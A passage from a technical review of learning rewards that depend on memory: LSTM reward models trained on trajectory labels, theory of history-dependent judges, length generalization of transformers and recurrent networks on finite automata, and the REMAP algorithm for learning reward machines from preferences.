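| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.2 / 101.8 | 13.0 / 3.033 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.42 / 120.2 |
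| Instance Space LSTM | 7.3 / 0.263 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 1.22 / 9.3 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 0.6 / 0.073 | 5.3 / 0.026 | 0.39 / 0.001 | 0.13 / 0.001 | 0.50 / 7.4 |

Memory helps to predict returns. Timer returns range from −50 to 50, and the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) falls from about 11 without memory to 0.8 with the best LSTM. But a model can predict returns well and still get the individual rewards wrong. On Timer, the Instance Space LSTM predicts returns far better than the memoryless network, but its step rewards are no more accurate. On Lunar Lander, even the best LSTM's step rewards are about as inaccurate as the memoryless network's. This is a problem when researchers have only human labels, because the agent trains on the step rewards but they can measure only the error in the returns.

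The Lunar Lander figures are also averages over the best five of ten training runs. Early and colleagues chose these five by the error in step rewards, which can't be calculated from human labels, although most of the rejected runs had also visibly failed to predict returns. Many of the rejected runs got stuck, with false negative rewards cancelling out positive rewards that were too large. This happened even though Early and colleagues knew that all the true rewards were positive and had already changed the head to discourage negative ones.

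### Training agents and adding noise

Agents trained with the CSC model did better than those trained with the other two LSTM versions and came closest to agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden information. Agents with the true reward but no hidden information did poorly, as a memoryless agent would in the coffee task. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, using a small task in which an agent without memory earns at most three quarters of the best possible reward, even if it knows the time.

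On Timer and Lunar Lander, the CSC agents outperformed agents that had the true reward and hidden information. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTM versions learned to land, but only those trained with the CSC version reliably learned to hover. The CSC model's learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hover zone, although the true reward was the same throughout. This error was useful because a spacecraft near the lower edge can easily drop out of the zone. It is hard to predict when such errors will help, since training only fits the returns.

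To imitate unreliable judges, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. Except for the step rewards on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the CSC model did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels. The CSC model is therefore fairly robust to random swaps, but not every human error is random. If a judge always underrates trajectories with a slow start, the network will learn this as a preference. Early and colleagues didn't test the effect of having fewer labels, and 5,000 exact returns is a lot compared with the 100 to 1,000 human comparisons per dataset that Kim and colleagues used.

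### Do the hidden states look like a reward machine?

Since h has only two numbers, each hidden state can be plotted as a point, coloured by the true hidden information. The plots for the CSC model on the Key task most resemble a reward machine. Points where the agent has the key and points where it doesn't lie in separate regions, much like u₁ and u₀ in the coffee example. However, the regions also divide by where the agent started, which doesn't affect the reward.

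The plots for the other tasks look less like a set of separate states. On Timer, the points lie along a curve in order of time and thin out around step 50, when the treasure changes from bad to good. On Charger, h varies with the charge level. The Lunar Lander points form two well-separated groups, one for fewer than 50 steps on the pad and one for 50 or more. A reward machine would need 51 states to keep that count, so the two groups match the stages of the task better than the machine's individual states. Turning such points into an automaton requires a further procedure called extraction. For each model, Early and colleagues plotted the training run with the most accurate step rewards, so the plots show each model at its best.

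The researchers also wrote test trajectories by hand and tracked h through them, which revealed a fault on the Key task. When the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there, h drifted into the region for having the key, and the model began to predict rewards. They suspect that the training data contained very few such trajectories, so a long stay in the treasure zone almost always meant that the agent had the key. An agent trained on this reward might learn to wait in the treasure zone without getting the key.

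A correct reward machine can't drift in this way, because waiting in the treasure zone produces no "key" event.

### A theory of judges with an internal state

Kausik and colleagues study mathematically, without experiments, how much feedback it takes to learn from a judge whose reactions depend on the past. At each step, the judge has an internal state u, such as amusement or frustration at the text so far, and the reward r(s, u, a) depends on it. The learner never sees u or the reward. It gets either a yes-or-no rating, whose probability depends on the reward, or a comparison, which depends on the difference between two rewards. Reward machines are a special case in which u is the machine's state.

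The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The judge's internal state doesn't affect the environment.
- The history of states and actions determines u completely. This excludes a judge whose mood changes because of a bad night's sleep.
- The learner has a set of candidate rules for u and the reward, and the true rule is among them.
- The average answer changes smoothly with the reward, so that answers always reveal something about it.

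For one of their algorithms, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

p²HS²A / ε² + p² d_E d_C / ε²

Here H is the length of an episode, p is the number of times per episode that the judge responds, and S and A are the numbers of environment states and actions. The first term comes from learning the environment and the second from learning the judge. The variety of the candidate rules matters, but the number of internal states doesn't appear. The covering dimension d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all the candidate rules. The eluder dimension d_E is, roughly, the length of the longest list of histories in which each answer could still surprise a learner who knew all the earlier answers. If judgements are a linear function of d known features of the trajectory, both dimensions are d.

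A combination lock shows why a small internal state doesn't guarantee easy learning. A lock with four digits and ten options for each needs a reward machine with at most six states: zero, one, two or three correct digits so far, open, and wrong. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, anyone can find the combination one digit at a time, and the relevant measure of difficulty is 10. If it clicks only at the end, which is like giving a whole-trajectory label, the measure is at least 9,998. Kausik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with the number of digits. The Key experiment avoided the problem because half of its trajectories were already successful.

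Comparisons create another difficulty when the people giving feedback are also the users, because both options should be good. An algorithm that treats the comparison as the reward will learn to present one excellent option and one terrible one. Kausik and colleagues instead draw both options from the policies that might still be optimal and choose the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The resulting bound has the same form as the one for yes-or-no ratings, but this doesn't imply that a comparison is as informative as the exact returns that Early and colleagues used.

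### Smaller bags

If a label at the end gives too little information, one remedy is to label shorter stretches. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, divide a trajectory into several bags, each with its own reward. A bag of one step gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and a bag that covers the whole trajectory gives the setting of Early and colleagues. In their experiments, learning got harder as bags got longer, as the lock example suggests. They replace the LSTM with a transformer whose final layer uses both earlier and later steps in the bag to divide the bag's reward among its steps.

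They also prove that dividing up the reward preserves the optimal policies if the rewards for the state-action pairs in each bag add up to the bag's reward. The coffee task doesn't meet this condition, because segments A and B have different labels but the same total under any Markovian reward. The guarantee would apply only if the state included some memory.

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, replace the plain sum of step rewards with a weighted one. Their transformer resembles the Preference Transformer but learns from numerical labels. It consistently outperformed the comparison methods on simulated movement tasks. The labels combined the tasks' own step rewards in unusual ways, for example by squaring their sum or emphasising the largest. Those step rewards were Markovian, so the experiments test unequal weighting more than memory for the order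 of events.

Other recent methods divide the label differently. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) predicts a probability distribution for each step's reward and accounts for dependence between steps. If the uncertainty is fixed, its training objective reduces to the usual squared error. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for bidding on advertisements, divides each bag's reward among its steps in proportion to exp(d/β), where d is a separate network's output for that step and β controls how evenly the reward is spread.

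In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2025) consider a health app that makes several activity suggestions a day and observes one reward at the end, the user's commitment to being active. Within a day, what happens next can depend on more than the current state and action. For example, a user who is tired of suggestions may ignore the next one, as well as giving the day a lower score. The models of Early and colleagues and of Kausik and colleagues don't allow for this, because in both the hidden state affects only the reward.

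## Sequences longer than those seen in training

Early and colleagues trained their LSTM reward models mostly on trajectories of exactly 100 steps. A robot that runs for an hour produces far longer trajectories, and its reward model's memory still has to work on them. Researchers have studied length generalization mostly outside reward learning, using strings of symbols instead of behaviour. They choose a finite automaton, train a network to reproduce its output on short strings, and test the network on longer ones. The automaton gives the right answer for a string of any length, so researchers can check the network's output without human judgement.

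### Four tasks for a finite automaton

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. Four of the tasks are regular, which means that a finite automaton can do them:

- Even Pairs: do the first and last symbols match?
- Parity Check: is the number of 1s odd or even?
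- Cycle Navigation: after a series of moves around a ring of five positions, where does the walker end up?
- Modular Arithmetic: what is the value of an expression without brackets, modulo 5?

In each cell below, the first number is the best accuracy that Delétang and colleagues got from ten random starts. The second is the average accuracy over three starts reported in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026), which used the same string lengths. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first two tasks and 20% on the others.

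| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 100 / 77 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 61 |
| Parity Check | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 50 |
| Cycle Navigation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 62 / 22 |
| Modular Arithmetic | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 24 / 54 |

Delétang and colleagues counted 90% accuracy as a pass, so both recurrent networks passed every task and the transformer passed only Even Pairs. They reported the best run to see whether an architecture could learn the right algorithm at all, but the averages show that a recurrent network doesn't always find it. Someone training a reward model with only human comparisons of short clips can't tell which run works best on long episodes.

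When a recurrent network succeeded, its memory looked much like an automaton's. On Parity Check, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol, although two would have been enough. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 regular languages and found that the hidden states usually matched a coarser automaton, with a few of the true states merged. A merged automaton accepts everything the original accepts and sometimes more. In the coffee task, merging "no coffee yet" with "carrying coffee" would mean rewarding an agent that arrives at the office without coffee.

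According to Delétang and colleagues, the transformer probably does poorly on longer strings because of its position codes. A transformer needs these codes to represent the order of its inputs, and longer strings produce codes that did not occur in training. When the task was to reverse a string, the first layer's activity looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. The table gives the best result from the five kinds of transformer they tried, one of which had no position codes.

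### How a transformer can skip the steps

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) gives a deeper explanation. An automaton reads 100 symbols in 100 sequential updates, whereas a transformer has a fixed and usually much smaller number of layers. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

One kind of shortcut combines events before it knows the machine's state. Segment A of the coffee example produces the events "coffee, none, office, none". Each event can be treated as a small table showing where the machine goes from each possible state. The network can combine the tables for the first two events, combine those for the last two at the same time, and then merge the results:

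| Events | From u₀ | From u₁ | From u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, none | u₁ | u₁ | u₂ |
| office, none | u₀ | u₂ | u₂ |
| all four | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ |

The machine starts in u₀, so it finishes in u₂, the same answer as reading the events one by one. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and 1,000 events would take ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind exists for every finite automaton. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the string. If each layer did one round, a seven-layer network could cover at most 128 events.

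Other shortcuts use the same number of layers for sequences of any length. For parity, the network can use attention to count all the 1s at once, and a later layer can convert the count into "odd" or "even". This conversion can fail on counts that are rare in training. In a random string of 100 zeros and ones, the count is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, so a network can do very well in training by memorising the right answers for these counts, without learning that 81 is odd.

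The experiments fit this account. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols. On new strings of the same kind, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy for every automaton. On parity, accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s but kept the length the same, and it was worst for counts of 1s that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings, while an LSTM stayed perfect in all these tests. Shifting the position codes at random during training helped with longer strings but didn't fix the problem, so unfamiliar positions can't be the whole explanation.

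A complete shortcut gives exactly the same answers as the automaton. The danger is that a partly learned one performs equally well on sequences of the lengths seen in training.

### Delivering coffee once or all day

Some automata are easier for transformers than parity. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) work out which regular languages transformers should handle at any length. They use C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. Earlier work had shown that transformers tend to generalize to longer strings on tasks that C-RASP can express and to fail on the rest. Yang and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP can express the language of a given automaton, in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic object computed from the automaton. How well transformers generalize can differ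 sharply between very similar patterns, such as repetitions of "ab or bbaa" and repetitions of "ab or aabb".

They tested the prediction on 125 languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near-perfect well beyond the training range for languages inside the group, but collapsed soon after that range for the others.

In the coffee task, the reward machine with states u₀, u₁ and u₂ never returns to a state it has left. Languages with this property are called R-trivial, and all of them are in the group that transformers should handle. If the agent has to deliver coffee all day, "coffee" switches the memory on, "office" switches it off, and every other event leaves it unchanged. This is a flip-flop, a standard building block of automata, and C-RASP can't express it. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer can learn to reward a single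 delivery in episodes of any length, but not repeated deliveries.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) reports that standard transformers fail on the flip-flop beyond the training range. One cause is that attention is spread over more steps as the sequence grows. In the Preference Transformer example, the coffee-machine step got 87% of the attention when there were three other steps. With 99 others and the same relevance scores, it would get 17%, and with 999 it would get 2%. Its score would have to rise with the length of the episode to keep the step's share the same.

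Even the favourable half of the prediction is about what a transformer can learn, which may differ from what it usually learns. Yang and colleagues chose each network's size and learning rate by its accuracy on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five that fitted the training lengths perfectly. Pert and colleagues included a task that only requires remembering the first symbol of the string. This task is also R-trivial, so a transformer should be able to learn it, but their two main transformer versions averaged 56% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The two studies also used different position codes and training labels, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the results.

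### Which failures have been repaired

Liu and colleagues fixed the parity failure by having the transformer write down intermediate results, as a language model does when it reasons step by step, and by making it favour recent inputs. The transformer then worked through the string one state at a time and matched the LSTM on longer strings. Training a reward model this way would require the correct intermediate states, which a preference label such as "A is better" doesn't include.

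Another approach is to repeat the same transformer layers more times for longer inputs. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this on a task in which five characters each hold a coloured ball and swap them in pairs. The network must predict who holds which ball at the end. They trained it on 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final answer as feedback. The table shows how often it got all five balls right.

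| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, one layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Repeated, four layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, twelve layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Repetition helps, but at 40 to 80 swaps even the best models did little better than chance. These results are for inputs that gave each swap as a single symbol. When the input described each swap in several words, the one-layer repeated model got 0.3% right at 11 to 19 swaps, despite being perfect on the training lengths. A reward machine's labelling function supplies events as single symbols, which suggests that good labels might help a neural model generalize too. Nobody seems to have tried this with human preferences.

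Recurrent networks have had a different problem. The LSTM has to process its input in order, which is slow on modern hardware. Newer designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet use a linear update, which computers can process in parallel. With a memory of one number, the update is

h ← a × h + b

where a and b depend on the current input. Parity is easy if a = −1 and b = 1 whenever the input is 1, because h then goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. But standard versions keep a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, h goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and creeps towards 2, until the computer can no longer distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number.

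Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this limit also applies to larger memories, where a matrix replaces a. To solve parity, the matrix's eigenvalues must not all be positive or zero. They therefore extended the allowed range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the modified networks solved parity perfectly at lengths up to 256, while the originals did no better than chance. Language models with this change trained stably at 1.3 billion parameters and performed about as well as the originals.

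The coffee task doesn't need negative numbers. A model can implement a perfect flip-flop by setting a = 0 and b = 1 at the coffee machine, a = 0 and b = 0 at the office, and a = 1 and b = 0 everywhere else. Again, training may not find this solution. Gated DeltaNet, a recent linear design, averaged 52% on Pert and colleagues' test of remembering the first symbol.

Pert and colleagues' own design did best. It merges neighbouring parts of the string in rounds, like the table of combined coffee events, so a string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds. Every round uses the same small network. They also trained the network to give the same result however the string is grouped, as a correct automaton would. The design was perfect on 18 of 21 tasks, and longer training strings raised the other three to at least 99.9%. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to short strings that didn't contain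 every combination the network needed to learn. Short clips of behaviour could also leave out combinations the network needs.

### How small errors add up

Delétang and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes declined slightly with length even in networks that passed, and suggested that tiny numerical errors build up. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each memory update has a chance p of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that the network can't recover from one. The chance that a sequence of T steps goes wrong is then

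1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Chance of an error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

At the speed of the walking robots in the Preference Transformer experiments, 1,000 steps take 30 seconds and 10,000 take five minutes. A network that is right on 99% of three-second clips could therefore be wrong in most five-minute episodes. A typical set of human comparisons would hardly reveal such errors. Five hundred comparisons between pairs of 100-step clips contain 100,000 steps, so an error rate of 0.00001 per step would produce about one mistake, which an inconsistent answer from a judge could easily hide.

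The assumptions are pessimistic for some tasks. In the all-day coffee task, a memory error lasts only until the next visit to the coffee machine or the office. In parity, a second error cancels the first, so with p = 0.001, about 43% of 1,000-step strings end with the wrong answer instead of 63%. Systematic errors, like the LSTM's drift in the Key task, may be worse than the assumptions predict.

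An exact automaton makes no errors of this kind, because a table lookup works as well on the millionth step as on the first. But it relies on correct event labels. If the coffee detector wrongly reports "coffee" on one step in 1,000, the machine has a 10% chance of being in u₁ after 100 steps without coffee, and a 63% chance after 1,000 steps. These are the same figures as for the faulty network. Once in u₁, the agent would earn a reward for walking into the office without coffee.

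Not all label errors accumulate in this way. A detector that misses 1% of visits to the coffee machine has a 1% chance of missing a single visit, whether the episode has 100 steps or 10,000. The effect of an error also depends on the automaton's state. A false "office" does nothing in u₀, but in u₁ it gives the reward for a delivery that hasn't happened, and a false "plant" ends the task from either state. A designer can use the table to find the most harmful false alarms and improve those detectors first. Some methods for learning automata from raw observations also allow for noisy labels.

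### From symbol strings to human comparisons

All the networks in these experiments trained on many exact labels for strings of symbols. Jung and colleagues used 12.8 million examples, in 100,000 batches of 128. Yang and colleagues used only about 8,000 training strings per language, but labeled each string with the correct state after every symbol. By contrast, Kim and colleagues had at most 1,000 human comparisons per dataset, and each answer applied to two whole clips.

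Having fewer labels may well change which architecture does better. Liu and colleagues hid some of the states during training on a hard automaton with strings of 100 symbols. The LSTM succeeded at every level of hiding they tried, but the transformer sometimes failed when few states were visible. This would favour recurrent reward models, although a missing label is very different from a wrong label given by a judge. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that earlier tests mostly used deterministic automata, and instead studies cases where the state is uncertain and only occasionally revealed to the network.

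There is little direct evidence on how preference-trained reward models handle longer sequences. The closest test found is in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which considers a Preference Transformer trained on 200-step segments and applied to episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Feeding in a whole episode fails because the positions after step 200 are new to the network. Cutting the episode into 200-step pieces avoids this but makes the reward periodic, because each piece starts with an empty memory. Kim and colleagues' sliding window avoids these restarts but still drops everything before the window.

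*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) varies segment length from 1 to 20 steps, but it does so with synthetic preferences, to compare different models of how people choose between segments. It doesn't test whether a reward learned from short segments stays correct on longer ones.

Reliable human judgements of long episodes would be hard to collect for such a test, and *PAWS* (2026) uses short segments for this reason. A task with a known rule would not need judgements of long episodes. In the Key task, for example, people could compare 100-step clips, and researchers could then check the learned reward against the true one at every step of a 1,000-step episode.

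## Learning a reward machine by asking for preferences: REMAP

A correct reward machine works on episodes of any length, so the difficulty is finding the correct one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents an algorithm for this called REMAP. REMAP chooses its own questions, which are of two kinds. In a preference query, it asks the teacher (whoever answers the questions) which of two event sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete machine and asks whether that machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample, which is a sequence that the machine gets wrong.

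### L*, the algorithm behind REMAP

REMAP adapts L*, an algorithm from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). L* learns a finite automaton that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. Where REMAP uses preference queries, L* uses membership queries, which ask whether the automaton should accept a particular string. L* also needs equivalence queries, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of membership answers, so membership queries alone cannot identify the target language (University of Warsaw lecture notes).

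L* keeps its answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix, a string that takes the automaton from its starting state to some other state. Each column belongs to a suffix, which tests what happens from there. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states. If their rows are the same, L* treats them as one state until an answer separates them. Before it can build an automaton, the table has to pass two checks:

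- It must be closed. Adding one symbol to a prefix must give a row that the table already has as a state. Otherwise a transition would lead nowhere, so L* makes the longer prefix a new state.
- It must be consistent. If two prefixes have the same row, adding the same symbol to both must again give matching rows. Otherwise a single state would have two destinations for one symbol, so L* adds a column that tells the two prefixes apart.

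L* then makes an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds that string and all its prefixes to the table and repeats the checks. The version in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* needs at most m equivalence queries for an automaton with m states, because each counterexample reveals at least one missing state.

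### Comparisons in place of labels

A judge's preference shows which of two sequences has the higher value, but not the values that belong in the table. REMAP therefore fills the table with variables and records each comparison as a constraint, such as x < y or x = y. It then merges variables that are equal, a step called unification. The table can then pass both checks even though it contains no numbers. Finally, a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints, assigns each remaining variable a value from a known list of possible outputs.

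Hsiung and colleagues illustrate this with two symbols, a and b, and two outputs, 0 and 1. A sequence has the value 1 if it consists of any number of a's followed by a single b, and 0 otherwise. If b means pressing a button and a means doing nothing, the reward is 1 at the first press and 0 at all other times.

REMAP starts with the empty sequence and its two extensions, a and b. The teacher says that the empty sequence and a are equally good and that b is better than both. After unification, the first two share the variable x, and b has the variable y, with x < y. No state has the row y yet, so the table isn't closed, and REMAP adds b as a second state. It then needs to know about ba and bb. Both turn out to be worth x, which completes the first hypothesis:

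| State | Value | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x | Start | Pressed |
| Pressed | y | Start | Start |

The outputs can only be 0 or 1, so the solver sets x = 0 and y = 1. This machine returns to the start state after every press, so it would also reward a second press. The teacher answers the equivalence query with the counterexample bab and its true value, 0.

REMAP adds b, ba and bab as prefixes. The empty sequence and ba both have the value x, so they look like the same state. But adding b to the empty sequence gives y, while adding b to ba gives x. The table is inconsistent, and REMAP repairs it with a new column for the suffix b:

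| Prefix | Value now | Value after one more b |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |
| bab | x | x |

There are three different rows, so the new machine has three states: not pressed yet, just pressed, and pressed earlier. The teacher confirms that the machine is correct. REMAP outputs a Moore machine, which Hsiung and colleagues convert into a reward machine.

### The coffee task in three hypotheses

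The coffee task shows what the intermediate hypotheses can look like. As a Moore machine, it has four states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, just delivered, and finished. The three events "coffee", "office" and "plant" can in principle occur in any combination, so there are eight input symbols. Suppose that any step with "plant" ends the task, and that a step with both "coffee" and "office" counts as a delivery if the agent already has coffee and as fetching coffee otherwise.

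REMAP first compares the empty sequence with the eight possible single steps. None of them gives a reward, so they are all equal and the table has one state. These comparisons don't determine whether the state's value is 0 or 1. If the solver picks 0, the first hypothesis never gives a reward, and the teacher might return the counterexample "coffee, office", whose value is 1.

The second hypothesis has only three states because it merges "finished" and "no coffee yet". An agent trained on it could break the plant, fetch coffee and still earn the reward. Given the counterexample "plant, coffee, office", REMAP adds a column for the suffix "coffee, office", which earns 1 from "no coffee yet" and 0 from "finished". The third hypothesis has all four states and is correct.

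The final table contains 135 distinct sequences, of which 72 include a combination that can't happen in the toy building, such as coffee and office in the same step. A human would still have to judge these sequences unless the designer removed the impossible symbols first.

### What the theorems guarantee

With exact equivalence queries, Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops and returns the smallest correct machine. Let n be the number of states in that machine, |Σᴼ| the number of possible outputs, and m the length of the longest counterexample. REMAP then makes at most

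n + |Σᴼ| − 1

equivalence queries. Each counterexample must either reveal the true value of one more variable or force at least one new state. The algorithm starts with one state and no known values, so it can make progress at most n − 1 + |Σᴼ| times. For the coffee task the limit is five, and the run above used three.

The number of preference queries is O(mn² ln(mn²)). The mn² comes from the size of the table. If |Σᴵ| is the number of input symbols, the table has at most

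(n + m(n + |Σᴼ| − 1)) × (1 + |Σᴵ|) × n

distinct sequences. The logarithm comes from sorting them by preference with quicksort. For the coffee task, the formula gives 684 sequences, five times as many as the run needed.

The O notation leaves out the number of input symbols, which doubles with every additional event. The smallest table that distinguishes the four coffee states has 91 sequences. With six events instead of three, there would be 64 input symbols and the smallest table would have 763 sequences, even if the new events didn't affect the reward. So it helps to choose a short list of events.

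Long counterexamples also require many more queries, because REMAP adds every prefix of them. The Oxford version of L* uses a binary search to find the one position in the counterexample where the hypothesis goes wrong. Each step only requires knowing whether two sequences have the same value, so REMAP could presumably run the same search using comparisons.

### Checking a machine by sampling

An exact equivalence query is easy for a program that already contains the correct machine. A person would have to read the proposed machine and work out whether it ever disagrees with what they want. Angluin (1987) had already compared equivalence queries with random sampling in *Queries and Concept Learning*, and REMAP has a version that uses sampling. The teacher draws random sequences, checks the machine's output on each, and accepts the machine if it finds no error. To be wrong on at most a fraction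 ε of sequences, except with probability d, the teacher must draw at least

(1/ε) × (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences for the k-th equivalence query.

For 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, the first query takes 369 samples and the fifth takes 647. If the coffee task used all five of its possible queries, the teacher would check about 2,540 sequences. Checking a sequence requires knowing its true value, which is the kind of label REMAP was supposed to make unnecessary. A program or a trained network acting as the teacher can answer thousands of these questions, but for a person they would be far more work than the comparisons.

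The 99% also depends on how the teacher draws the sequences. Hsiung and colleagues choose a random length, averaging five steps, and then pick each symbol at random. In the coffee task, only about 1.6% of such sequences end with a delivery. A machine that never gives a reward would therefore be more than 98% accurate, although an agent could learn nothing from it. The chance of accepting this machine is 67% with 25 samples and below 0.1% with 500.

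Only about one in 7,500 samples is longer than 40 steps, so testing on them would probably also miss an error that appears only after 40 steps. With exact equivalence queries, the guarantee covers sequences of every length.

### Tests on 14 tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks from OfficeWorld, the grid-shaped office that Toro Icarte and colleagues used, and ten from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In OfficeWorld, the agent might have to deliver coffee and mail to a room, or patrol several rooms in order. In CraftWorld, it gathers materials and builds tools or other objects in a set order while avoiding hazards. A program with access to the true reward machine answered all the questions. The researchers ran REMAP 100 times for each of the 14 machines.

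With exact equivalence queries, REMAP recovered the correct machine every time, as the proof guarantees. With sampled queries, the share of runs that succeeded approached 100% as the number of samples increased. Hsiung and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learned machine made no errors on a large test set, which had about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks and up to 24.6 million for the others. They also trained agents on the learned machines. The gap in reward between these agents and agents trained on the true machine shrank to zero as the number of samples increased.

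People can miss faults in a reward machine even when they can read it clearly. Six of the CraftWorld machines, written by earlier researchers, were ambiguous because two different transitions applied if two events happened in the same step. Hsiung and colleagues had to repair them before the tests.

For the exact version, the number of preference queries closely followed

0.2114 × N ln N

where N is the number of distinct sequences in the final table. A table of 1,000 sequences takes about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would need exactly 1,000 membership queries. That is a surprisingly small penalty for using comparisons. Quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items that are all different. REMAP probably gets away with far fewer because the sequences fall into a handful of classes, so one answer of "equally good" can put a sequence in its place. The formula must be too low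 for small tables, since sorting N items takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and it drops below that for N under about 110. For the 135 sequences of the coffee run, it gives 140 comparisons.

### Why 140 comparisons when 43 might do?

Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of questions. Consider all Moore machines with four states, eight input symbols and two outputs, the size of the coffee machine. There are 32 combinations of state and symbol, each with four possible destinations, and four states with two possible outputs each. That gives at most

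4³² × 2⁴ = 2⁶⁸

machines. A comparison has three possible answers, so q comparisons can distinguish at most 3^q machines. To single out one of 2⁶⁸, one needs at least 68 / log₂ 3 comparisons, or about 43. Machines that differ only in the names of their states do the same thing, which lowers the figure slightly. If the judge can't answer "equally good", the limit rises to 68.

REMAP needs more than three times the lower limit of 43 comparisons, and it also needs counterexamples. Reaching that limit would require every comparison to split the remaining machines into three equal groups. One reason for the gap is that most answers are predictable. Only ten of the 135 sequences in the coffee run end with a delivery, so in about 86% of random pairs the two sequences would be equally good.

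REMAP also sorts all the sequences in its table instead of looking for the most informative pairs, and the value of many of these sequences seems obvious to a person. For example, nothing earns a reward once the plant is broken, but REMAP has to query each of the eight symbols after "plant" separately because it can't assume that they behave alike. In return, the method is simple enough to prove correct and, unlike the calculation of 43, doesn't require the number of states in advance.

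A small set of candidates can be narrowed down quickly only if some questions divide it well, and in some cases none do. The lock in the work of Kausik and colleagues has four digits with ten options each, and it doesn't click until the end. Any two wrong combinations are equally good, so when the judge compares them, the answer rules out only those two. In the worst case, it takes about 5,000 comparisons to find the right one among the 10,000 possible combinations, although nine three-way answers would be enough in principle.

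The same lock is easy to learn with an exact equivalence query. The learner's first hypothesis is that no combination opens it, so the teacher has to reply with one that does. In the coffee task, too, the teacher supplied the sequence "coffee, office", which is most of what the learner had to find out. A count of REMAP's comparisons therefore leaves out the teacher's counterexamples, which are some of the most valuable help it receives.

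### What REMAP assumes about the judge

The program that answered REMAP's questions always answered correctly and consistently. A person who had a 1% chance of getting each comparison wrong, at random, would have a 24% chance of answering 140 of them without an error. At 5%, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. If the judge mistakenly calls two sequences equal, unification merges their variables everywhere in the table. That single error may later contradict another answer and leave the solver with no solution. It may also go unnoticed, because sorting avoids asking the same thing twice, and produce a wrong machine. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers for future work.

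The judge also has to compare sequences by their value at the final step, which is unusual. Segments A and B, in which the agent visits the coffee machine before and after the office respectively, both end with an uneventful step in the hallway. Both therefore have the value 0, and the judge must call them equally good. The judge must also prefer "coffee, office" to "coffee, office, none", although the second only adds a moment of waiting after the same delivery. Most people would probably judge by whether the coffee had arrived. From their answers, REMAP would learn a machine whose output stays at 1 after the delivery, and an agent trained on it would keep earning rewards for doing nothing.

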